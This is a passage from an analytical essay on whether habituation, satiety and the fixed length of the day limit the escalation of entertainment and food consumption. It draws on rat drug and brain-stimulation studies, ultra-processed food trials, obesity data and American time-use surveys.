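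Both groups of rats behaved as if they had a target intake of cocaine. When the researchers made each injection weaker or stronger, the rats adjusted the number of injections to keep their intake fairly constant, but the rats with six hours of access a day kept theirs at nearly twice the level of the other group. *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999) reports that the six-hour rats' intake was still raised two months after the researchers cut their access to one hour a day.

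In a follow-up study to find out why, the researchers implanted electrodes in a reward area of the rats' brains and measured each rat's threshold, the weakest current it would work for. A higher threshold means the rat needs more stimulation to find it rewarding. In the six-hour rats, the threshold rose from day to day, and it started rising before their cocaine intake did. Rats whose thresholds rose faster also escalated their intake more (a correlation of 0.78). Average intake rose from about 76 injections a session to 125.

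Koob and colleagues doubt that tolerance, a weaker response to the same dose after repeated use, explains the escalation. After escalation, a dose of cocaine still lowered the threshold by as much as before, but from a higher starting point. They think the rats' ordinary state had become worse and the drug was making up for it. In a separate test that showed how this might begin, ten or twenty injections had no effect on the threshold two hours later, while forty left it raised the next day.

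Ramborger and colleagues also found no role for tolerance, but they emphasise wanting. They gave 37 genetically varied rats two-hour cocaine sessions and then six-hour ones, and occasionally injected a fixed dose and measured how far each rat ran. The dose's effect on running shrank over the experiment in 22 rats and grew in 14, but the two groups took similar amounts of cocaine. A better predictor of intake was how active the rats were, and how often they visited the lever's position, in the minutes before the lever appeared. Rats that at first showed little of this interest caught up during the six-hour sessions, in both interest and intake. The interest was also stronger after two or three days without the drug, so a rest may restore the wanting for a reward as well as the pleasure it gives. But running doesn't measure pleasure, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Koob and colleagues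 are right about the worsening baseline.

Cocaine is an extreme comparison for entertainment because it acts directly on the brain's reward chemistry. Redden treats drug addiction as an exception to the rule that enjoyment falls with repetition. Lloyd and colleagues present evidence that stimulant drugs slow habituation to other rewards, and we can't assume that films do the same. The rat experiments show that a weakening reward doesn't always lead to lower intake, but they don't show how often people respond to a fading pastime by doing more of it.

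Even in the drug experiments, escalation had a limit. When Koob's laboratory gave rats access to heroin for 23 hours a day, their intake rose markedly by the third week, peaked by the fifth and then stayed level. By then the rats were physically dependent, and a drug that blocks heroin's effects caused clear signs of withdrawal.

### Does novelty wear out too?

Producers can counter boredom with novelty, but novelty may eventually stop working too. In laboratory studies, a stimulus that revives a habituated response does so less each time it appears, which psychologists call the habituation of dishabituation. In O'Brien's example, volunteers who ate popcorn with chopsticks enjoyed it more than those who used their hands, but the advantage had gone by the second round.

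A novel stimulus may also have to be strong to restore a habituated response. Stahlman et al. (2011) tested crabs that had stopped withdrawing from the sight of a predator. A ten-second noise at 89 decibels didn't restore the response, but a 50-second noise at 95 decibels did. If audiences responded the same way, producers would need ever louder interruptions, and habituation would drive escalation.

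All these experiments repeated the same interruption, but a feed can vary its clips. Someone who watches two hours of 30-second clips a day sees 240 of them. To avoid repeating a clip within three weeks, a platform needs about 5,000. The song experiment found little recovery after three weeks, so suppose that a clip needs a year. The platform then needs about 88,000, which is a small library for a service with millions of contributors, and generative AI makes it cheap to add more. If an algorithm can learn to predict when each viewer will get bored, the people running the service don't need to know.

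The calculation assumes that boredom with one clip doesn't spread to the others. How far it spreads depends partly on how people sort what they see. Redden describes people who tired of the same assortment of jellybeans more slowly when the labels gave each flavour than when they just said "jellybean". People also tired more slowly of nature photographs under specific headings, such as birds or deserts, than under general ones, such as animals or nature. A viewer could therefore go on for a long time while each clip seems like a new joke, face or place, but may tire of thousands of clips at once, including ones not yet made, if they all start to seem like more of the same.

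The jellybean and photograph experiments measured enjoyment over a short session, so they can't show which kind of viewer most people become after a few years. People tire of any single song, joke or format, even an exaggerated one, unless it is intense enough to escape habituation. They tire of a varied stream only if boredom with one item spreads to others faster than new items arrive and interest in old ones recovers. Generative AI delivers new items faster, but if its output looks alike, it could also make boredom spread faster.

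## Does satiety stop people before harm?

Food is the strongest case for the view that natural limits prevent harm, because the body has signals that end a meal but none that end an evening of videos. If people who can feel full still eat more than is good for them, a stop signal alone is not enough to prevent excess.

### What ends a meal

As the stomach fills, its wall stretches, and nerves signal this to the brain. When fat and protein reach the small intestine, cells there release cholecystokinin (CCK), a hormone that helps end the meal. The gut also releases glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) and peptide YY (PYY). Both reduce appetite, and GLP-1 slows stomach emptying. Ghrelin, a hormone the stomach produces, by contrast increases hunger.

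Leptin reduces how much people eat over days and weeks. Fat tissue secretes it, so a person who gains fat has more of it in the blood. Researchers suspected such a signal existed long before anybody found it. *Fat-free mass and resting metabolic rate are determinants of energy intake*, a paper on theories of appetite, traces the idea to the physiologist Gordon Kennedy, who proposed in the 1950s that body fat sends a signal through the blood to the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain.

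People also tire of the particular food they are eating. In 1981 the psychologist Barbara Rolls and her colleagues asked people to rate eight foods, gave them one for lunch, and then asked them to rate all eight again. Liking fell more for the food they had eaten than for the others. This effect, called sensory-specific satiety, helps explain why someone who doesn't want more stew may still want pudding. Variety can therefore delay the end of a meal. In another of the group's experiments, people ate about a third more when their sandwiches had four different fillings than when they all had the same one.

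Appetite hormones are worse at reversing weight gain than one might hope. According to *Dietary and Behavioral Strategies for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance*, a review, people with obesity who lost about 13% of their weight had 23% more of the hunger hormone ghrelin afterwards, and still had 16% more after keeping the weight off for a year. Their levels of the fullness hormones PYY, GLP-1 and CCK fell. The review also reports that people with obesity release less PYY and GLP-1 after a meal than lean people do, both before and after losing weight. This difference could be a cause or a result of their weight gain.

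### What happens when the food changes

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made largely from extracts of other foods, plus additives. Most sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced breads count. The term comes from the NOVA classification, and researchers disagree about whether it groups foods sensibly.

In the best-known trial, *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019), 20 adults stayed in a hospital ward for four weeks and ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. The meals on the two diets offered the same calories and similar amounts of sugar, fat, salt and fibre. Including snacks, people were offered about twice as much food as they needed and could eat as much or as little as they liked.

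Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, with a standard error of 106. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

The participants didn't rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. This counts against the simplest superstimulus account, in which people eat more of a food because they like it more. But they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute, perhaps because soft food is easier to chew and swallow, which lets more of it reach the stomach before the gut's signals take effect. The solid ultra-processed food also had more energy per gram, 1.96 kcal against 1.06. Someone who felt full after 500 grams would have eaten about 980 kcal of it, compared with 530 kcal of the other food. Hall and his colleagues had matched the meals' overall energy density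 only by adding drinks, which do little to make people feel full.

Protein may also have played a part. People ate almost exactly the same amount of it on both diets, as if they kept eating until they had enough. Protein supplied 14% of the calories offered in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6% in the other, so a person would need about 11% more calories on the ultra-processed diet to get the same amount. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the extra eating.

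Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested eating speed separately in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one made of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly and the other of foods that people eat quickly. The difference in speed affected how much people ate throughout the two weeks. Texture, which manufacturers could change, therefore seems to be part of the problem.

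A few findings favour the sceptic. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, which reanalysed the meals from the 2019 trial, reports that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals, so they are not simply eating until their stomachs are full. The extra eating also shrank over the two weeks, as daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) argues that if this had continued, the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks.

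That forecast is fragile because it assumes that intake on the unprocessed diet was constant, when it was also falling slightly. The gap between the diets averaged 508 kcal over the two weeks and 459 in the final week, which implies about 557 in the first. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would take nearly five more weeks to close. Both estimates extend a straight line from only two weeks of data, which is weak support, and only a longer trial could show whether the body eventually compensates.

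Later trials help a little. In a Japanese trial, nine men ate about 814 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food, according to Louie's *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026), which criticises how other scientists have reported this work. The diets differed in fibre, and both the men and the researchers knew which diet was which. In a Danish trial of 43 men, the men's reported intake did not differ between the diets, but according to Rutigliani and colleagues they lost weight on the minimally processed one.

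In the longest trial, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), 55 overweight adults in England had food delivered to their homes. They were already getting about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. Each diet lasted eight weeks and followed the British government's advice on healthy eating.

| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Result |
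|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food |
| Japan, 2024 | 9 | 1 week | 814 kcal a day more, and 1.1 kg more weight gained |
| Denmark, 2025 | 43 | 3 weeks | Similar reported intake, weight loss only on minimally processed food |
| England, 2025 | 55 | 8 weeks | Weight down 1.1% on ultra-processed food and 2.1% on minimally processed food |

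People in the English trial lost weight even on ultra-processed food, so processing doesn't always override satiety. On the minimally processed diet, they lost about twice as much weight and their ability to control cravings improved about twice as much. But ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet, and nobody did while on the ultra-processed one. Louie counts this in favour of ultra-processed food, since a diet helps only people who stick to it. The difference would also be expected if ultra-processed food is harder to resist.

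There is good evidence that satiety does not keep people's food intake steady when the food changes. Their weight depends on how much extra they would go on eating for years, which is much less certain.

### Where the weight gain stops

Weight gain limits itself, because a heavier body uses more energy. *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight* (2011), which presents a mathematical model from Kevin Hall's group, gives a rule of thumb for an average overweight adult: each extra kilogram adds about 24 kcal to what the body uses in a day. Someone who starts eating 500 kcal a day more than before, and keeps it up, will gain weight until the heavier body uses the extra 500 kcal. That happens at

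500 / 24 ≈ 21 kg

The model predicts that half of the weight gain happens in roughly the first year. An adult 1.75 metres tall who started at 75 kg would weigh about 85 kg by then and eventually level off near 96 kg. Their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) would rise from 24.5, in the healthy range, to 31.3, which doctors class as obesity. Consumption has a limit in this example, but the limit is too high to prevent obesity.

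The calculation assumes that the person goes on eating the extra 500 kcal, but satiety should make them want less as they gain fat. In *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction*, Hall estimates how strongly appetite responds to a change in weight from people taking drugs that make them pass sugar in their urine, so that they lose calories without trying to eat less. Their appetite rose by about 95 kcal a day for every kilogram they lost.

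Suppose that appetite falls just as strongly when people gain weight. If the food pushes intake up by 500 kcal a day, each kilogram gained takes 95 kcal off appetite and adds 24 kcal to what the body uses. The gain G then stops when

500 − 95G = 24G

which gives G = 500 / 119, or about 4.2 kg. Intake ends up only about 100 kcal a day above where it started.

| Daily push from the food | Weight gained if the extra eating lasts | Weight gained if appetite pushes back |
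|---|---|---|
| 100 kcal | 4 kg | 0.8 kg |
| 250 kcal | 10 kg | 2.1 kg |
| 500 kcal | 21 kg | 4.2 kg |

Two correct calculations of weight gain could differ by 17 kg, depending on whether they assume that appetite resists gain as strongly as it resists loss. The evidence suggests that it doesn't. According to a UK government expert group, the median weight of 20- to 40-year-olds in England rose by 6.2 kg between 1999 and 2009. If appetite fell by 95 kcal a day for each kilogram gained, that rise would have required a push to eat about 740 kcal more a day. This is more than the American trial found even with a diet that was four-fifths ultra-processed, so a weaker response to gain is a more plausible explanation.

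The expert group estimated that over the decade people took in an average of only about 16 kcal a day more than they used, less than a small bite of biscuit. Skipping that bite each day would not necessarily have prevented the gain, because a heavier body uses more energy and intake had to keep rising to exceed use. By the end, people needed roughly 150 kcal a day more than at the start just to stay at their new weight.

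If food had changed once and then stayed the same, weight would have risen for a few years and levelled off. When a population gets heavier for decades, some cause of weight gain must keep increasing. Food could become steadily denser in calories, cheaper or easier to get, people could move less each year, or the same change could reach more people each year.

### The obesity record

Rutigliani and colleagues report that obesity in the United States rose from about 12% of the population in 1980 to almost 35% in 2016, while the ultra-processed share of what Americans eat stayed within a few percentage points of its 1988 level. They take this as evidence against blaming processing, and it is a problem for anyone who treats ultra-processed food as the only cause. But a steady share of a growing total means people ate more ultra-processed food, and the foods in that category could have changed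 a good deal without changing its share.

The American obesity rate seems to have stopped rising recently. The US government's national survey, which weighs and measures people, found obesity in 42.4% of adults in 2017–18 and 40.3% between August 2021 and August 2023, a difference small enough to be chance. Gallup's polls, which use self-reported height and weight and give somewhat lower figures, show a clearer fall, from 39.9% in 2022 to 37% in 2025. In England the rate rose from 15% of adults in 1993 to 28% in 2019, and was 29% in 2022. The World Health Organization estimates that adult obesity worldwide more than doubled between 1990 and 2022.

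Satiety could explain a plateau in obesity. If food stops getting harder to resist, the model predicts that weight will level off within a few years, at a higher level than before. The timing is consistent with this, since the American obesity rate was already flat when regulators approved semaglutide, a drug that mimics GLP-1, for weight loss in June 2021.

Satiety is much less convincing as the cause of a fall in obesity. People had the same gut hormones during the decades when weight was rising, and those hormones resist weight loss. Weight-loss injections are a better explanation. Gallup found that the share of American adults who had used them to lose weight rose from 5.8% in early 2024 to 12.4% in 2025. If one user in four dropped below the threshold for obesity, that would account for about three percentage points, roughly the whole fall. One in four is a guess, but a reasonable one,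 since people on semaglutide lost about 15% of their weight in its main trial.

Drugs such as semaglutide act on the same system that failed to stop the weight gain. The body breaks down its own GLP-1 within minutes, while half of a semaglutide dose is still in the blood after a week. Hall's model suggests that these drugs lower appetite and also weaken the rise in hunger that normally follows weight loss. If a drug lowered appetite by 500 kcal a day, and hunger still rose by 95 kcal a day for each kilogram lost, the person would lose about 4 kg. If the drug also halved that rise in hunger, they would lose 7 kg.

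A stronger satiety signal reduces overeating, which supports the sceptic's idea of how a limit works. The same effect also shows that the natural signal was too weak for the food on sale, and that millions of people needed drugs to strengthen it.

### Selling to people who are full

In 2001 the economist Ulrich Witt offered an explanation of why consumption keeps growing even after people have enough to eat. Some wants, such as hunger, are fairly easy to satisfy, but others, such as the wants for pleasant sensations and other people's recognition, are much harder. When customers' hunger is satisfied, a food company can change its product to serve those other wants, or make each portion less filling.

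Wilhelm Ruprecht applied this idea in 2005 to the history of sweeteners. Sweet things were scarce for most of history, until cane sugar and then beet sugar made them cheap and people came to eat a great deal of them. But sugar also contains calories, so a person who was full or worried about getting fat had a reason to stop. Saccharin, which chemists discovered in 1879, and later artificial sweeteners separated sweetness from calories, so someone who has had all the calories they want can still drink another diet cola.

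This case also shows that getting around satiety need not harm anyone. The diet cola drinker takes in more sweetness and fewer calories than someone drinking regular cola, so the firm sells more than satiety would once have allowed, and the customer's weight may benefit. Sugary drinks get around satiety in a worse way, because their calories do little to fill people up.

The feeding trials suggest that manufacturers have found similar ways around each of the other signals, whether or not they meant to. Dense food fits more calories into the same stomach volume. People finish soft food before their gut hormones have had time to act. An assortment of flavours keeps people eating because they tire of one food faster than of food in general. People don't have to like the new food better than the old one for any of this to happen, so a ceiling on liking, such as the bliss point, would not prevent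 it.

In 2024 Nestlé launched a line of frozen meals for people taking the drugs, with small portions and added protein. This is roughly what Witt would predict, that a company will try to sell customers something other than quantity when they can't eat as much.

### Reward without a stop signal

Experiments on rats in the 1950s nearly removed satiety. James Olds, a psychologist who had just arrived at McGill University, was trying to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain and missed. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the table where it had last received a current. Olds and Peter Milner then put rats in a box with a lever that delivered a brief pulse to the brain, and the rats pressed it repeatedly.

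The pull of electrical brain stimulation could be stronger than hunger. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes Olds's description of a rat that had gone without food for 24 hours and was put in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there and stop, and never reached the food. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds describes other rats that could eat for only 45 minutes a day, just enough to stay healthy. When they could press for stimulation during that time instead, they almost gave up eating, and would have starved if the experimenters hadn't stepped in.

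In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains for up to 48 hours without a break. Whether they became satiated depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, slowed down. One pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Olds thought this looked like genuine satiation.

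Rats that could press a lever to stimulate electrodes in their hypothalamus showed no satiety, and kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours. In daily one-hour sessions, rats with electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus often reached 5,000 presses an hour, and they kept to the same rate for months without habituating.

Many rats pressed faster when hungry than when full, but only at certain strengths of current. At 10 microamperes, one rat pressed three times as much when hungry, but the difference disappeared at higher currents. In that rat at least, being full reduced pressing only when the reward was weak.

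The rats did limit the strength of the current, however. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows an experiment in which each press of one lever raised the current slightly and each press of another lowered it. Two rats, tested for four and six hours, switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. Rats can therefore have a preferred intensity, like a person's bliss point, and still never reach a point where they have had enough.

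An electrode bypasses the senses, which no film or game does. The box also gave the rats little else to do. People tire of a song or a joke, but no hormone builds up in their blood as they watch or listen, so ordinary entertainment probably falls somewhere between Olds's two groups. The rat that pressed the lever for 26 hours stopped only when it fell asleep, and it went back to pressing at the same rate when it woke up.

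## Are the hours already full?

Even a person who never tired of a screen would have to sleep, as the rat at the lever did, and sleep takes about nine hours of the day. Firms can make a product more appealing, for example by making a biscuit sweeter or softer, but this doesn't add hours to the day.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote about this scarcity in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. He compared information to rabbits. A world full of rabbits is short of lettuce because the rabbits eat it, and information uses up attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". By this reasoning, generative AI adds a great deal of information but no attention.

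Simon also pointed out that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. If a newspaper sells for $4 and takes an hour to read, a reader who values an hour at $20 gives up $24 in total, five-sixths of it in time. A free video feed takes only the viewer's time. Time is therefore a better place than money to look for a limit on entertainment, although researchers looked at money first.

### A fixed share of the budget?

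In the 1960s the newspaper owner Charles Scripps suggested that Americans' spending on mass media followed the general economy and hardly depended on which media existed. McCombs (1972), in *Mass Media in the Marketplace*, tested this against forty years of figures and named it the principle of relative constancy. Newspapers, books, radio and television sets, cinema tickets and the like accounted for 3.46% of consumer spending in 1929 and 3.14% in 1968. The average over the period was 3.04%, with a standard deviation of less than 0.2 percentage points.

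Television was the hardest test. The share of American households with a set rose from about one in forty in 1947 to more than five in six by 1959. Consumers spent over $10 billion on television between 1948 and 1959, yet the share of their spending that went to media fell. McCombs concluded that the money came from rising incomes and from cinemas, whose takings fell from $1.50 billion in 1948 to $1.17 billion in 1953.

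According to *Globalization and the Contribution of the Media Economy to a National Economy*, studies published in 1980 and 1986 supported the principle with longer runs of data, but a 1991 study found that consumer spending on media rose dramatically during the 1980s. Lacy and Noh (1997), in *Theory, Economics, Measurement, and the Principle of Relative Constancy*, argue that the principle's terms are imprecise and that existing economic models explain media spending better. Dupagne (1997), in *A theoretical and methodological critique of the principle of relative constancy*, criticizes its assumptions.

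Even if people did spend a constant share of their income on media, this would restrain escalation only weakly, because their spending would grow with their income. American consumers spent $2.73 billion on media in 1929 and $16.84 billion in 1968, though inflation and population growth account for part of the increase. A budget also does not limit the hours that people spend on something free.

### Television grew into new free time

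Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, began tracking in 1949, when the average household watched 4 hours and 35 minutes a day. Viewing peaked at 8 hours and 55 minutes in the 2009–10 season and had fallen to 8 hours and 13 minutes by autumn 2015, according to Nakashima's Associated Press article *Nielsen* (2015).

These figures are so high partly because Nielsen counts a household as watching whenever at least one member is (HD News Plus, 2018). A couple who watch a two-hour film together add two hours to the total, but they add four if they watch it separately at different times. Individuals watch much less. In the 2008–09 season the average American watched for 4 hours and 49 minutes a day, according to Nielsen's *Average TV Viewing for 2008-09 TV Season at All-Time High*, which attributes the growth in viewing to more sets, more channels and heavier use of video recorders.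 By 2018 the average for adults was 4 hours and 20 minutes.

Galbi (2001), in *Communications Policy, Media Development, and Convergence*, worked out where the hours had come from. The main evidence is time diaries, in which people record everything they did in a day. Free time here means the time left after paid work, family care, sleep, meals, washing and related travel.

| Hours a week, US adults | About 1925 | 1965 | 1995 |
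|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 26 | 35 | 41 |
| Television | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Reading | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| All media | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Everything else | 19 | 20 | 21 |

The evidence for 1925 is patchy, but the pattern is clear enough. Free time grew by 15 hours a week, and media use filled 13 of them. People read less but spent about the same time on everything else, because television mostly occupied hours that earlier generations had spent working. McCombs cites a 1961 study of American children with a similar result. After television arrived, they went to bed at the usual time and played with other children as much as before, but spent less time on comics and films.

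Galbi concludes that programme content did little to determine how long people watched television. In the mid-1980s, 68% of Soviet households could receive at most two channels, all state-run, while 88% of American households could receive at least five. Yet employed men watched for 14.5 hours a week in the Soviet city of Pskov and 14.6 hours in the United States. Employed women watched for 10.7 and 12.1 hours respectively. If the same is true of newer media, a more gripping programme mostly takes viewers from other programmes and adds few hours to the total. But one city is weak evidence, and neither country's broadcasters could tailor a channel to each viewer.

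### American time since 2003

Free time has since stopped growing, at least in the United States. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whom Galbi cites, projected that it would rise by 24% between 1995 and 2040, but there is little sign of that so far. The best evidence is the American Time Use Survey, in which thousands of people each year report what they did the day before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives the averages for 2025, and the bureau published the same table for 2003. Both cover everyone aged 15 and over, with or without a job, on all seven days of the week.

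| Hours a day | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8.57 | 9.03 |
| Paid work, including commuting | 3.69 | 3.32 |
| All leisure and sports | 5.11 | 5.16 |
| Television | 2.58 | 2.61 |
| Socialising | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Games | not listed | 0.40 |
| Reading | not listed | 0.27 |
| Leisure computing | not listed | 0.22 |

Americans' leisure grew by three minutes a day in 22 years. It was slightly higher in 2017, at 5.24 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Television grew by about two minutes, and that category now includes video on any kind of screen. Streaming, smartphones and personalised recommendations arrived or spread during those years, yet the time Americans spent watching something as their main activity hardly changed. This is probably the sceptic's best single piece of evidence about hours.

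What people do with the rest of their leisure has changed. The 2003 table has no separate line for games, but it does have a total for relaxing, which includes television, games, reading, leisure computing and simply sitting and thinking. Without television, that total rose from 1.09 hours to 1.34, or by 15 minutes a day. Socialising fell by 12 minutes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), the news release for the 2025 results, shows the same trade over a shorter period. Between 2015 and 2025, games and leisure computing rose from 25 minutes a day to 37, and socialising fell from 41 minutes to 35. (A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, so that year's averages are a little less reliable than usual.)

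Television viewing could grow for decades without reducing people's other free-time activities because free time was growing too. When total free time is flat, more time spent on one activity means less for others.

### Has media use peaked?

There are signs that people have reached a limit with some media. The research company GWI analysed the online habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries for the Financial Times. In the developed world, time on social media peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024, to 2 hours and 20 minutes a day. The fall was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users, though 16- to 24-year-olds were still spending over two and a half hours a day, according to FlowingData. Usage rose and fell smoothly over more than a decade, so the decline wasn't just the end of a temporary rise during the pandemic.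 In North America, however, use was still climbing, and by 2024 it was 15% higher than in Europe.

Listening has been steady for longer. Edison Research has measured Americans' total audio time since 2014, and the average has stayed at around four hours a day, according to Media Confidential's *Edison* (2026). Podcasts and on-demand streaming have changed what people listen to over that time. People can easily listen while driving or cooking, so a shortage of free time can't fully explain why listening levelled off.

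S&P Global's *Social media in the US is still driven by a generational divide* (2025) reports nearly the reverse of the GWI findings, in which young people were cutting back and North Americans were not. In its survey, Generation Z adults put their social media use at 5.1 hours a day, up from 4.5 in early 2023, while the average for all American adults fell from 2.7 hours to 2.4. The two sources cover different countries and dates, and the Generation Z figure comes from only part of a sample of 2,500, so I would not rely heavily on either trend.

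The strongest evidence against a plateau is total media time. *US Time Spent With Media 2026* (Cramer-Flood), a forecast from the research firm eMarketer, puts it at nearly 13 hours a day for American adults in 2026 and still rising slightly. Ten years earlier, *U.S. Adults Are All About Their Smartphones and Online Video Streaming* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported a Nielsen total of 10 hours and 39 minutes. eMarketer and Nielsen count differently, so the gap between these numbers isn't a reliable measure of growth.

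### How thirteen hours fit into a day

Americans are awake for about 15 hours a day and spend some of that time working, cooking, eating and looking after children. In the 2025 diaries, television, games, leisure computing and reading add up to only 3.5 hours. Both this figure and eMarketer's could be right, because the diaries record one main activity at a time, while industry totals count each screen separately even when people use several at once, as PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains.

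Someone might drive for an hour with the radio on, then watch a two-hour film while scrolling on a phone for half of it. An industry total would count four hours of media, with one hour of radio, two of video and one of phone use. A time-use diary would show an hour of travel and two hours of television.

This overlap is older than the smartphone. Galbi added up industry figures for 1998 and got 65.9 hours of media a week, when people had 41 hours of free time. About 70% of that media use must have accompanied something else. The industry total was then a little over three times the media time recorded in diaries, and is now nearly four times that recorded in diaries. The comparison is rough because the categories and age groups differ, but it suggests that much of the recent growth has come from using media alongside other activities.

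The diaries surely miss some media use. They show 13 minutes a day of leisure computing, the category that should include most social media, yet the people in S&P's survey reported 2.4 hours of social media. Some respondents may have overestimated, but a person who checks a phone 40 times a day, in queues and during meals and adverts, will rarely list any of it as a main activity.

Whether the hours are full therefore depends on how media use is counted. Media are the main activity for about two-thirds of leisure time, which leaves 1.7 hours a day of conversation, exercise, rest and other leisure that media could still replace. If exposure during other activities also counts, people are already exposed to media for much of the waking day.

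### Where the ceiling gives

People who use two screens at once add hours to the industry total without lengthening the day. In Nielsen's 2015 data, which Nakashima reported, the number of Americans aged 18 to 34 using a smartphone, tablet or internet-connected television device in an average minute rose by 26% in a year, to 8.5 million. The number using television, radio or a computer fell by 8%, to 16.6 million. These figures imply that the newer devices gained about 1.75 million users in an average minute while the older ones lost about 1.44 million, so about four-fifths of the growth replaced older media and the rest was additional.

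The added exposure gets less attention. The measurement firm TVision, cited by PPC Land, found that viewers see about 24 minutes of television adverts a day and pay attention to nine of those minutes. Simon argued that attention is the scarce resource, so multitasking weakens his argument less than it weakens one based on counting hours.

Faster playback fits more material into the same time. Someone who listens to podcasts for four hours at one and a half times normal speed hears six hours of speech. Shorter items have a similar effect, since halving the length of each clip doubles the number that fit into an evening. There must be a speed at which people can no longer follow what they hear or see, but until then a limit on hours doesn't limit the number of stimuli, and producers who can't get more of people's time can still fit more into the time they have.

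The diaries don't show entertainment cutting into sleep, although an hour less sleep would lengthen the average person's leisure by about a fifth. Americans reported 28 minutes more sleep a day in 2025 than in 2003, and the increase was almost the same for men and women. This is not conclusive, because the survey counts naps and lying awake as sleep. Someone who uses a phone in bed from eleven until one might well report going to bed at eleven. The average can also rise while a minority of heavy users sleep less.

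The displacement is clearest in time spent with other people. Socialising has fallen by a quarter since 2003. The share of Americans who socialised on an average day fell from 38% in 2015 to 30% in 2025. Teenagers aged 15 to 19 now spend an hour and a half a day on games and leisure computing, more than any other age group.

The diaries can't show what caused this. People who see less of their friends may turn to games because they are lonely, and someone who plays online with three friends is also socializing in a way, though the survey would probably record it as gaming. Experiments that pay people to give up an app are better at separating cause from effect. But if games and feeds are part of the reason, the fixed length of the day doesn't prevent this harm and may add to it. Leisure time is limited, and when a new pastime arrives, people can drop an evening with friends more easily than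 sleep or work.

### If paid work disappeared

Work is the largest block of waking time that entertainment could take over. The economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst argued in 2017 that this had begun to happen among American men in their twenties, whose working hours had fallen more than older men's. They found that gaming and recreational computing were a "leisure luxury" for young men, an activity that takes a disproportionate share of any extra free time. They estimated that improvements in games and computers since 2004 explained about half of the increase in young men's leisure and would have cut their working hours by 1.5% to 3%. The effect is modest and the estimate depends on an economic model, but it means that an attractive enough product may increase the time available for it.

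Working hours could also shrink for reasons unrelated to entertainment. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI takes over people's economic roles as well as their cultural ones. Paid work takes 3.32 hours a day, averaged over everyone. If all of it disappeared and all the freed time went to leisure, leisure would rise by 64%, from 5.16 hours to 8.48. The gain would be very uneven, because people who work on a given day work about eight hours, while retired people would gain nothing.

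People would probably not spend all of that time on leisure. Between 2003 and 2025, men's paid work fell by 44 minutes a day, but their leisure rose by only 10 minutes, while their sleep rose by 27 and their housework and other household activities by 15. Some of this reflects an ageing population. Americans aged 75 and over, few of whom have jobs, average 7.4 hours of leisure a day, which is well above the national figure but about an hour short of 8.48 hours.

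How much of the extra leisure would go to media is even less certain. The table shows three possibilities, starting from today's 3.5 hours of television, games, leisure computing and reading as main activities.

| What happens to the freed 3.32 hours | Leisure (hours a day) | Media (hours a day) | Rise in media time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become leisure, and media keep their present share | 8.5 | 5.8 | 64% |
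| All become leisure, and media take 13 hours in every 15, as from 1925 to 1995 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 82% |
| About a fifth become leisure, as for men since 2003, and media keep their present share | 5.9 | 4.0 | 14% |

The second row matters most because it is based on the last time free time grew on this scale. Between 1925 and 1995 it rose by 58%, and most of the gain went to media that were primitive by today's standards. The third row fits more recent behaviour, but most men kept their jobs in those years, and it is easier to sleep through a few spare minutes at the end of a working day than eight empty hours.

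A lack of money could limit media time even if people had enough free hours. McCombs found that consumers cut their spending on media in the Depression of the 1930s, and advertisers pay for free services only because the audience has money to spend. If people lost their jobs and nothing replaced their wages, they would have many more hours for media, but media firms would earn much less from each hour.

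## What does competition change when the hours are full?

When people have no more hours to give, a media company can still grow by taking hours from another company. American leisure time has barely grown since 2003, so most growth now has to come that way.

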